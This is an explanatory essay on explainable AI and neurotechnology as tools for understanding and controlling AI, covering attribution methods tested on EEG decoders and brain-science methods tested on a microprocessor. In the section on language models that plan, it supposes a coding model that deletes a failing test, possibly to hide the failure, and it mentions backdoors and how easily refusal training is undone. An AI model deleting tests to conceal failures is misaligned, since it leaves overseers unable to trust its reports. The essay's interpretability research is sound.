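# Neurotechnology and explainable AI as routes to understanding and controlling advanced AI systems

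## What the two routes are and what each can observe

Explainable AI is a family of computer science methods that aim to show a person why an AI system produced a given output. Neurotechnology, a field of medicine and physiology, covers any tool that directly records or alters the activity of a nervous system, from electrodes on the scalp to implants in the brain. Both fields deal with large networks that nobody designed part by part, and researchers now propose both as ways to make advanced AI systems safer.

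Explainable AI has a direct use, since someone who knows how a system reaches its answers has a better chance of catching a dangerous one. The argument for neurotechnology is less direct. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate, and these abilities depend on how the brain is built and how it learns, so brains may contain something worth copying into machines. Mineault and colleagues accept that humans also wage war and fall for manipulation, and they recommend copying selected properties of the brain rather than all of it.

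To control an AI system, in this context, is to detect, correct or limit what it does. An auditor who finds a hidden fault before release detects it, and an engineer who alters the network so that the fault disappears corrects it. A filter that blocks harmful output limits the system, and it can do so without anyone knowing why the system produced that output. (Neurotechnologists also use "control" for a person moving a cursor or a robotic hand through brain activity, which is a different thing.)

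### What a trained network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, loosely modelled on brain cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, and the w's are the weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. Training fixes the weights and the number b. The rule f often just replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation, the value it takes while the network processes a particular input. Suppose a unit with this rule has weights 2 and −1, and b is zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give it an activation of 5, while inputs of 0 and 1 give a sum of −1 and so an activation of zero. Activations vary with the input while the weights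 stay the same.

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the layers. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" step lets the model draw on the most relevant other tokens as it processes each one. The last layer scores every possible next token. The program then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation.

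A training program sets the network's weights by feeding it examples, measuring its errors and making adjustments that reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of this process uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces, although no programmer specified either. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that they do not need to understand the network it produces, and almost never do.

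### Why having every number is not an explanation

Students can learn and understand the code that defines an object-recognition network, which can fit in under 100 lines. After training, the network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that we know everything about the trained network, but nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already described the same puzzle. Researchers have an artificial network's complete wiring, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and the entire training history, so lack of data cannot be what stops them from understanding it.

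They lack a shorter description that a person can follow and use. The 2015 paper includes a case where one exists, a linear network (one with no bending rule f) of 5,000 units whose wiring confines its activity to six dimensions. An analyst can recover those six dimensions, and how they evolve, from the network's noisy spontaneous activity alone, and can then describe that activity with six changing numbers instead of 5,000.

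Researchers disagree about whether a large trained network allows anything similar. Lillicrap and Kording doubt it, and think that for now people understand networks best through how they develop and learn. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) accepts that a satisfying description isn't guaranteed, but argues that there should at least be one more compact than a list of all the weights and activity values, and that the same is true of the brain.

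The training recipe leaves out much of what a developer needs to know to control a model. A developer can know exactly how a model was trained and still not know whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to some trigger. Finding out requires at least a partial description of the finished network. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of explainable AI that tries to work out the computation inside a trained network, aims to provide such a description.

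Researchers have had some small successes. Sharkey and colleagues recount how a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the transformer used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised this method only in retrospect, and an investigator who looked only for the human method would have missed it. Compact descriptions therefore exist, at least for toy networks.

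### What an explanation is for

Some image networks recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Sharkey and colleagues mention this as an example of machines and people reaching the same answer by different means. The example also helps distinguish three uses of an explanation.

A user may want to know why the network labelled this photograph "fish". Feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, can show this by highlighting the fingers. A safety tester wants to know whether the network will recognise a fish on a reef, with no hands in sight. One highlighted photograph doesn't settle that, because the network may also respond to fins and scales when they are all it has, so the tester needs to know what the network does across the whole class of pictures. An engineer who wants to stop the network relying on fingers needs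 to find the part of the computation responsible and a way to alter it without damaging the rest.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. They treat explaining individual decisions as a separate strand of research. An advantage of their definition is that failed predictions can disprove a claim to understand a network, whereas a user may be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong.

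Success at one of these jobs does not bring success at the others. Developers routinely change a model's behaviour through further training without explaining how the model works. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that such training mostly makes shallow edits to what is already in the network, which would help explain why others can so easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can also explain a behaviour without being able to change it reliably. A 2022 technique called ROME tried to locate and rewrite individual facts inside a language model, but later work exposed flaws in it. Sharkey and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers had not yet found the right components to intervene on. Prediction has the most ambitious goal, which is to justify the claim that no mechanism in the network would make it deliberately misbehave. As of January 2025, Sharkey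 and colleagues thought a strong version of that claim would need substantial progress in both taking networks apart and describing the pieces.

### What the instruments record

Brain cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Most neurotechnology for recording the brain measures either electrical activity or the changes in blood supply that follow it.

| Method | What it picks up | Detail in space | Detail in time | Surgery | Use in people |
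|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp EEG (electroencephalography) | Combined voltage of large groups of neurons | Coarse, on the order of centimetres | Milliseconds | None | Routine |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen | Millimetres, or less in the strongest scanners | Seconds | None | Routine |
| Electrodes on the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Voltage of local groups of neurons | Millimetres | Milliseconds | Opening the skull | Epilepsy patients; some interface trials |
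| Electrodes in the cortex | Pulses of individual neurons | Single neurons, in a small patch | Milliseconds | Opening the skull and piercing the tissue | Tens of people with interfaces |
| Functional ultrasound | Changes in blood volume in small vessels | Tenths of a millimetre | Around a second | Usually an opening or "window" in the skull | Early experiments |

Grill, Chestek and colleagues (2026) report in *A roadmap to navigate the future of neural engineering* that no existing technique measures neural activity directly, across the whole human brain and without surgery, in fine detail in both space and time. EEG tracks neural activity as it happens but cannot locate it precisely. fMRI locates it more precisely but relies on a blood response that lags behind the activity, and a typical measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Grill and colleagues think it unlikely that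 anyone will image the human brain at the level of single neurons within ten years.

Surgically implanted electrodes record in detail, but only over a very small area. The standard implant in human studies is the Utah array, a grid of 64 to 100 silicon needles, each 1.5 mm long. Surgeons often implant several, and 256 channels in total is now common. However, an array more often has about 20 useful channels than 100, and the signal deteriorates over the years. The recorded pulse of a single neuron can also change in size by an average of 35% from one day to the next, probably because the tissue shifts slightly around the electrode.

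These implants are the basis of the most capable brain-computer interfaces, in which a program called a decoder turns recorded brain activity into commands, text or other signals for a machine. Non-invasive interfaces use EEG or other recordings. For a decade or more, decoders mostly used the Kalman filter, a fairly transparent statistical method. According to Grill and colleagues, all the recent high-performance results come from neural networks, which engineers often retrain daily to follow the drift. The best instruments for reading the brain therefore now rely on models that are themselves hard to interpret.

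Functional ultrasound is the least proven of the five. Mineault and colleagues rate its decoding results so far as quite modest, but note that they come from a very small volume of brain and that a field of view thousands of times larger is possible in theory. Nobody has yet achieved this in people, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

### Access to brains and to artificial networks

The largest recordings of single neurons come from animals. Researchers have recorded up to a million neurons at once in mice by making the neurons glow when they are active and watching them through a microscope. This is still a small part of the mouse brain, which has tens of millions of neurons. Mineault and colleagues say that near-complete recordings at the single-neuron level exist only for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for zebrafish.

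A researcher studying an artificial network can read every weight and activation, without noise, for any input. Cortical neurons are noisy, and estimating a neuron's underlying firing rate from a single trial usually takes a powerful statistical model. Mineault and colleagues say that much of the neuroscientist's toolkit exists to cope with noise and missing data, problems that AI researchers do not have.

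The gap is wider still for interventions. In activation patching, a researcher runs a language model on a sentence about Paris and stores the activations at one point in the network. The researcher then runs the model on a matching sentence about Rome, with the stored values pasted in at the same point. If the answer switches from Italy to France, that point carries information about the city. The researcher can repeat the test at every layer and token, changing nothing else. In a brain, electrical stimulation sets off neighbouring neurons indiscriminately. Patterned optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off, is more precise, but Mineault and colleagues say few laboratories have adopted it.

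Only those who hold a model's weights have all this access. Some developers publish the weights, but others let outsiders use a model only through an online interface, where they can see the text that goes in and comes out but nothing of the model's interior. Brains are also more neatly organized in some respects. Neurons with similar responses tend to sit close together, and different regions do different work, whereas artificial networks appear to represent concepts in a more entangled way. Many brain circuits also feed back on themselves, and some of the strongest tools in neuroscience rely on this feedback, which has no clear equivalent in transformers.

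Researchers already have the complete access to artificial networks that neuroscientists would like to have to brains, yet large networks remain mostly unexplained. A perfect recording of a human brain would presumably present the same difficulty that Lillicrap and Kording described, with a far larger list of numbers.

### Where the routes meet

Work in the two fields connects in four ways:

- Researchers apply the same methods of analysis to both kinds of network, for instance by disabling a component to see what behaviour changes, although Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI research may already have absorbed many of the insights neuroscience has to offer.
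- Engineers use explainable AI to check the decoders in neurotechnology, which Grill and colleagues regard as crucial if researchers and clinicians are to validate decisions made with AI.
- Developers can train AI models on brain recordings, in the hope that a model will pick up something of how people reach a judgement as well as the judgement itself.
- Some researchers propose brain-computer interfaces as a channel through which people could supervise AI systems, an idea that depends partly on how many bits per second a person can send.

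## Feature attribution tested on decoders of brain signals

A feature attribution for a photograph is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which pixels the network ought to have used. Decoders of brain signals allow a partial check. The area of cortex that moves the right hand lies on the left side of the head, beneath electrode position C3, and the area for the left hand lies on the right, beneath C4. A decoder of imagined hand movements should therefore draw mostly on electrodes around C3 and C4. If the attribution scores cluster around the eyes instead, either the decoder uses the wrong signals or the attribution method misidentifies the signals it uses, and the main difficulty is determining which.

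Researchers who explain their decoders do so mainly to check them against physiology. *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces* (Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena, 2023) narrowed about 1,250 search results to 84 studies that applied an explanation method to a brain-computer interface. Most of these studies were meant to confirm that the decoder had learned something neurologically sensible, and the next most common aim was to improve or debug it. But few researchers explain their decoders at all. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) found 5,951 papers on EEG and neural networks in a search in late 2021, and only 33 that used some form of explanation. It also reports that 60 to 70% of deep learning studies on EEG do nothing to remove artefacts, the stray signals from eyes, muscles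 and equipment.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the decoder. It takes one recording, makes perhaps a hundred slightly altered copies and runs the decoder on each. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the decoder's output from the alterations, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the scores. If the output drops whenever LIME weakens the signal from electrode C3, C3 gets a large score. This works as long as the decoder behaves roughly linearly over the range of the alterations.

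Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) treats the input features as the team. Write v(S) for the result that a group of features S achieves without the others. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins the group. The first bracket makes the expression an average over all the orders in which the features could join.

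Suppose a hypothetical decoder distinguishes imagined left-hand from right-hand movements using two channels, C3 and C4. Its accuracy is 50% with neither channel (chance), 70% with C3 alone, 60% with C4 alone and 90% with both. C3 adds 20 percentage points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 25 points. C4 adds 10 or 20 points, so its value is 15. The two values sum to the full 40-point gain over chance, and the 10 points gained only by combining the channels are split equally between them.

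This example divides up accuracy over many trials, but SHAP more often divides up a single output. Then v(S) is the decoder's average output when the features in S keep their real values and the rest take values from other recordings. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable and advanced intelligent processing in the brain-machine interaction*, describe developers who used this method to score the channels of a decoder that decodes movement from infrared measurements of blood oxygen. With 64 electrodes there are about 18 billion billion possible groups, so the software has to approximate the scores. Mixing values from different recordings can also produce signals that no brain would generate. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* warns that, for this reason, methods that alter the data can give less faithful explanations.

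Gradient saliency is the simplest method that uses the network's internals. It scores each input xᵢ by the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes when that input changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients. The method's weakness is saturation. Suppose the output rises in proportion to a voltage until the voltage reaches 1, then stays flat. At a voltage of 3, the gradient, and so the score, is zero, even though the voltage is the reason the output is high.

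Integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, often an input of all zeros, and ends at the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and zero after that, so the score is 3 × ⅓ = 1, equal to the rise in the output. The scores depend on the choice of baseline, and the right choice is often unclear.

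Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output back through its layers one at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same. The unit from the previous section, with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1, had an activation of 5. Its inputs contributed 6 and −1, so those are their LRP scores. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same scores here. More generally, one common version of LRP comes very close to this "input × gradient" method in networks whose units all replace negative numbers with zero.

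### When an eye movement earns the high score

Experiments on imagined movement often show a marker on the left or right of a screen to tell the participant which hand to imagine moving. People glance at the marker, and their eye movements produce a voltage that nearby electrodes pick up. Suppose a second decoder uses C3 and an electrode beside the eye. It is right 50% of the time with neither, 60% with C3 alone, 88% with the eye electrode alone and 90% with both. Adding the eye electrode raises accuracy by 0.38 without C3 and by 0.30 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.34. The Shapley value of C3 is only 0.06.

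Both invented decoders are 90% accurate, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The score of 0.34 is also correct, since this decoder does depend on the eye. An engineer would want to know that before the device leaves the laboratory, because at home there is no marker to glance at. If glances are good enough for the purpose, an eye tracker is cheaper. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal give stroke rehabilitation as a case where the mistake would do harm. The patient is meant to practise activating the brain regions that control the limb, and a decoder that responds to some other signal would reward the wrong activity.

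A high score for an electrode doesn't identify the source of the signal it picked up. Electrodes near the eyes also sit over the front of the brain, so a high score there could come from eye movements or from brain activity. The engineer could distinguish the two by showing the markers in the centre of the screen, or by recording eye movements separately and subtracting their signal, and then measuring accuracy again. Removing that electrode would be a weaker test, because voltages spread through the head and reach other electrodes.

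### Scrambling the network

All of this assumes that the scores describe the decoder. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of that assumption, using networks that classify images. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the map of scores each time. A map that describes what the network learned should change as those weights are replaced. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

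Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions of the image from the activations in a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed had done well on other measures of quality. People presumably trusted them partly because they produce attractive pictures.

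The result for integrated gradients was mixed. The bird in the photograph was still recognizable in the map of scores after several blocks of the network were scrambled, and the sizes of the scores stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became random almost as soon as scrambling began. Such methods multiply gradients by the input, so the shape of the input appears in the scores regardless of what the network has learned.

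*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakens the case against guided backpropagation. It used images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly to the bird because little else is in the picture. Failing the 2018 test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but the result also depends on the task.

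### Simulated EEG with a known answer

A method could pass both scrambling tests and still point to the wrong place, since a map may change with the weights without being accurate. To measure accuracy, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal simulated EEG. They placed artificial sources at chosen points in a detailed model of the head, calculated the voltages that would reach 62 scalp electrodes in one-second windows, and added noise. They therefore knew when, where and at what frequency each signal occurred.

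The researchers trained networks on three tasks. The first was to distinguish brief deflections that differed in timing, direction or source, the second to distinguish bursts in four frequency bands, and the third to tell whether a source was in the left or right half of the brain. At the lowest of five noise levels, the networks were at least 98% accurate on all three. At the highest, accuracy fell to 74% for the brief deflections and 42% for the frequency bands, where guessing would give 25%, and to 72% for left against right, where guessing would give 50%. For the first two tasks, the researchers scored each of twelve attribution methods by the share of its total relevance that fell on the true signal. For the third, they measured how closely each method's map matched the true pattern across the scalp. They also repeated both 2018 scrambling tests.

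| Method | Timing | Frequency | Location | Map changes when weights or labels are scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Best | Good | Yes |
| LRP, input × gradient | Close behind | Close behind | Good | Yes |
| GradCAM | Poor | Poor | Among the best, but falls off quickly in heavy noise | Yes |
| Gradient saliency | Good | Good | Good | Too little |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Among the worst | Too little |
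| GradCAM++ | Worst | Among the worst | Good | Too little |

DeepLIFT resembles LRP but avoids saturation problems by measuring every contribution against a reference input, here an array of zeros. GradCAM identifies timing poorly because it uses a late layer, where the network has already compressed the time axis, and then stretches the result back to full length.

The finding about gradient saliency matters most in practice because gradient saliency was the most common method in the EEG studies the researchers reviewed. It often highlighted the right part of the signal, but it highlighted much the same part after they had scrambled the network. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had found that plain gradients pass scrambling tests. The two studies used different networks, data and measures of similarity, so each result could be right for its own setting. A researcher with a new decoder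 would do best to run the scrambling tests on it, which is not much work.

The comparison did not include LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients, although DeepLIFT is closely related to SHAP. Simulated EEG lacks many of the artefacts that make real recordings difficult. All the networks shared one convolutional design, which slides small filters along the signal, whereas many newer decoders are transformers.

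### Newer and larger decoders

Researchers still use gradient maps. *Spontaneous Spatial Cognition Emerges during Egocentric Video Viewing through Non-invasive BCI* (2025) decoded position and orientation from the EEG of people watching first-person video, and used plain gradients to work out which electrodes mattered. The scores for position were highest near the central electrodes, which the paper takes as a sign that sensorimotor or parietal areas are involved. Given the simulation results, that inference needs support from a second method or a scrambling test.

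Researchers have since turned to foundation models for EEG, networks that developers train on thousands of hours of recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) applied a version of LRP designed for transformers to one such model, LaBraM. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. The researchers began with heartbeat detection, a task where they knew which electrodes should matter, because a heartbeat produces a small voltage on the scalp that is strongest at the electrodes nearest the heart. The network trained on this task reached about 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode closest to the heart in their set-up.

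They then used a public dataset of 109 people who opened and closed a fist, or imagined doing so, in response to a target on the left or right of a screen. They trained LaBraM in three ways, five times each, and tested it on people whose data had not been used in training. Only two of the fifteen runs did clearly better than guessing, with accuracies above 70%. In the unsuccessful runs, relevance concentrated around the eyes. These networks had fitted their training data, probably through glances at the target, but what they learned did not carry over to new people.

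The two successful runs relied on electrodes at the sides of the head, but the electrodes with the most relevance lie closer to brain areas associated with eye movements than to the hand area. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues conclude that even the good decoders may depend on brain activity related to eye movements. This shortcut is harder to deal with than the voltage of the eye itself, because a filter for eye artefacts might well leave real brain activity in.

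Different training runs often produced the same map with plus and minus reversed, so the researchers interpreted only the size of the scores. This calls for caution, because size was the part that survived in a scrambled network when related methods were tested in 2018. The maps may therefore merely reproduce the input, though a second experiment offers some evidence against this. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained networks to predict arousal and pleasantness, two aspects of emotion, from the same virtual-reality recordings. The maps for the two differed, whereas maps that merely reproduced the input should have looked alike.

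In the same comparison, the arousal maps included a group of central electrodes above the sensorimotor cortex, which may reflect a bodily readiness that goes with arousal. Participants reported their feelings by moving a thumb on a touchpad, but thumb movement seems a less likely explanation. They reported pleasantness with the same thumb, and the central group did not appear in the pleasantness maps. The networks were right only about 55% of the time, so this hypothesis needs a separate experiment.

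Two broader evaluations found maps that mostly look sensible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined six EEG foundation models on ten datasets and found that relevance generally fell on regions that suited the task, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy decoding. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) compared several attribution methods and found none that was best for every model and task. The methods agreed fairly well with clinical knowledge about location, for instance by highlighting the front of the head for people with depression, but electrodes there also pick up blinks, which weakens this evidence. The methods did much worse at identifying which moments in a recording mattered, and most combinations of model and method had low temporal fidelity.

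### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better engineering might fix some of these faults, but one limit is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can be no better than guessing at whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if one feature moved a little from its present value.

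The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

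The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range the user cares about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

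Under these assumptions, take any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, and any rule for deciding between them from the scores alone. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the second is. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

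Two models with a single input each show why. The baseline is 0 and the present value is 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising as the input increases past 1. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 1.2 by the time the input reaches 0.8, then falls, passes through 1 when the input is 1, and keeps falling. Both outputs change from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the present value, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But slightly increasing the input from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every score and every pair of local behaviours. Two models can also behave identically near the input and still receive very different scores. A score of zero for the eye electrode would therefore not prove that a decoder ignores the eyes.

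The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the network's behavior near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was severe because each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a saliency map to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

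Despite the theorem, attribution works for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user who knows more about the model than its attribution scores may also be able to draw sound conclusions. Users can also always change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Rajpura and colleagues found that research on brain-computer interfaces had largely not explored explanations based on this kind of intervention.

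### Language models that plan over many steps

A decoder of hand movements makes one decision from a few seconds of signal, while a language model working on a long task makes thousands, one for each token. An analyst who scores how much each input contributed to the five-thousandth token will probably find that the most important inputs are tokens the model wrote shortly before. To trace the original cause, the analyst has to explain those tokens too, and then the ones before them, and any error carries over from one step to the next.

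Even accurate scores would leave out most of what a safety tester wants to know. Suppose a model that writes software deletes a test that its code keeps failing. The scores might highlight the error message, whether the model wrongly classed the test as obsolete or its activations encode a plan to hide the failure. The two cases differ in what the network computes from that message. Attribution graphs, which trace influence between features inside a network, are meant to capture this difference. Testers also have no counterpart to the motor cortex to check the scores against, since nobody knows in advance where in a long prompt the evidence of a plan should appear.

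Attribution is more useful where a system makes one decision at a time and a person can test the result. If the scores for a filter that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons show that it reacts mainly to the name of a substance, a tester can put the name into a harmless question, leave it out of a dangerous one, and see what the filter does. Attribution is also more useful when it scores larger units, such as whole documents. An engineer who wants to know which of ten documents led a model to a short answer can run the model with every combination of them, which takes 1,024 runs, and calculate exact Shapley values for the probability of that answer. The 1,024 results are more informative than the ten scores calculated from them.

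## Brain-science methods tested on a microprocessor

Researchers can check an attribution method on simulated EEG because they put the signal there themselves. To check a method for explaining how a whole system works, they need a system that people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used a computer chip. Jonas says in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that the chip appealed to him because people understand it at every level, unlike anything in biology. Many neuroscientists believed that their main problem was a shortage of data, and that bigger recordings and better algorithms would reveal how the brain processes information. With a chip, Jonas and Kording could record everything, run the standard analyses and compare the results with the engineers' design.

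### The chip and its design

Versions of the chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. An earlier project had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches. A simulator based on this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall starting up, with nobody playing. They treated the games as if they were three behaviours of one animal.

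The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch on the parts required to carry it out. To add, the arithmetic unit sums two numbers and sends the result to a register (a small store inside the chip) or back to memory. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Most computer science students learn this description, and Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the analyses would lead towards it.

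### What each analysis found

Jonas and Kording first applied an algorithm that neuroscientists use to sort cells into types by their connections. They ran it on the part of the chip that holds three registers, and it produced groups of transistors with recognisable functions. One group stored bits in step with the chip's clock, two others mostly inverted signals, and another connected the registers to a shared data line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so these "types" reflect a transistor's position in the circuit. The groups also don't show that the processor fetches and carries out instructions. The wiring diagram was still necessary for simulating the chip.

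Jonas and Kording then tested lesions by jamming each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checking whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped exactly one, and the rest made no difference. Each transistor does some small job, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if its start-up happens to need that job. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells are dedicated to Donkey Kong.

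A tuning curve plots how often a neuron fires against some property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor as firing each time it switched from off to on, and plotted its firing rate against the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting the brightness. They probably responded this way because the stages of a game differ both in what appears on the screen and in what the chip is computing.

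In some recordings of real neurons, any two cells fire almost independently even though the population as a whole is strongly coordinated. Similarly, when the chip ran Space Invaders, pairs among 64 of its transistors were very weakly correlated, yet a model based on independent transistors badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. This shows that the transistors work together, as they must in any functioning chip, but it doesn't show what they do.

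Jonas and Kording also averaged transistor switching over patches of the chip, much as fMRI averages over neurons. The averages had rhythms that differed by region, and their strength fell with frequency roughly according to a power law. Some neuroscientists take a power law in brain signals as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a critical point, on the border between order and disorder. The 6502 chip probably does not do this, and its rhythms are by-products of its computation.

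From these regional averages they tried to work out which parts of the chip influence which, using a measure called Granger causality. It compares two ways of predicting a signal Y:

Yₜ = Σ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

Yₜ = Σ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + Σ bₖXₜ₋ₖ + e′ₜ

The first formula uses only the past of Y, and the second adds the past of another signal, X. If the errors e′ are reliably smaller than the errors e, X "Granger-causes" Y. Despite the name, this measures prediction. If some unrecorded part of the chip drives X and then, a moment later, Y, X will help predict Y without affecting it.

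The analysis correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder influences the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Nobody could have told which results were correct without knowing the chip's design.

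The last analysis applied dimensionality reduction, which describes a large set of signals as mixtures of a few underlying ones, to all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording approximated the table of activity, X, by a product WH, where H holds a few time courses, W holds the amount of each time course in each transistor, and no entry in either is negative. They used six time courses because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, but they explain little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording could recognise the signals only because they had a list of them, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

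### Three objections

The study attracted attention. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) says that *The Economist* called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* calls the paper controversial. Jonas and Kording themselves discuss the main objections to it.

The most obvious objection is that a processor is not a brain. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel on a huge scale, and typically have orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Several of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. But every program on a processor shares the same adder and registers, whereas brain regions are more specialised, so tuning curves and lesions may well reveal more in a brain than on a chip. Jonas and Kording accept that tuning curves are arguably better justified in brains, but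 their view that there is little reason to expect any of their methods to be more meaningful there seems too strong.

The chip produced weak correlations between pairs of transistors, regional rhythms and a power law, much as brains do. If a machine with one kind of component and no plausible critical point produces these patterns, then finding them in a brain is weak evidence for theories that attribute them to a critical point or to different kinds of cell. The objection does not weaken this argument, which gets stronger the less a chip resembles a brain, because the patterns then arise in very different systems.

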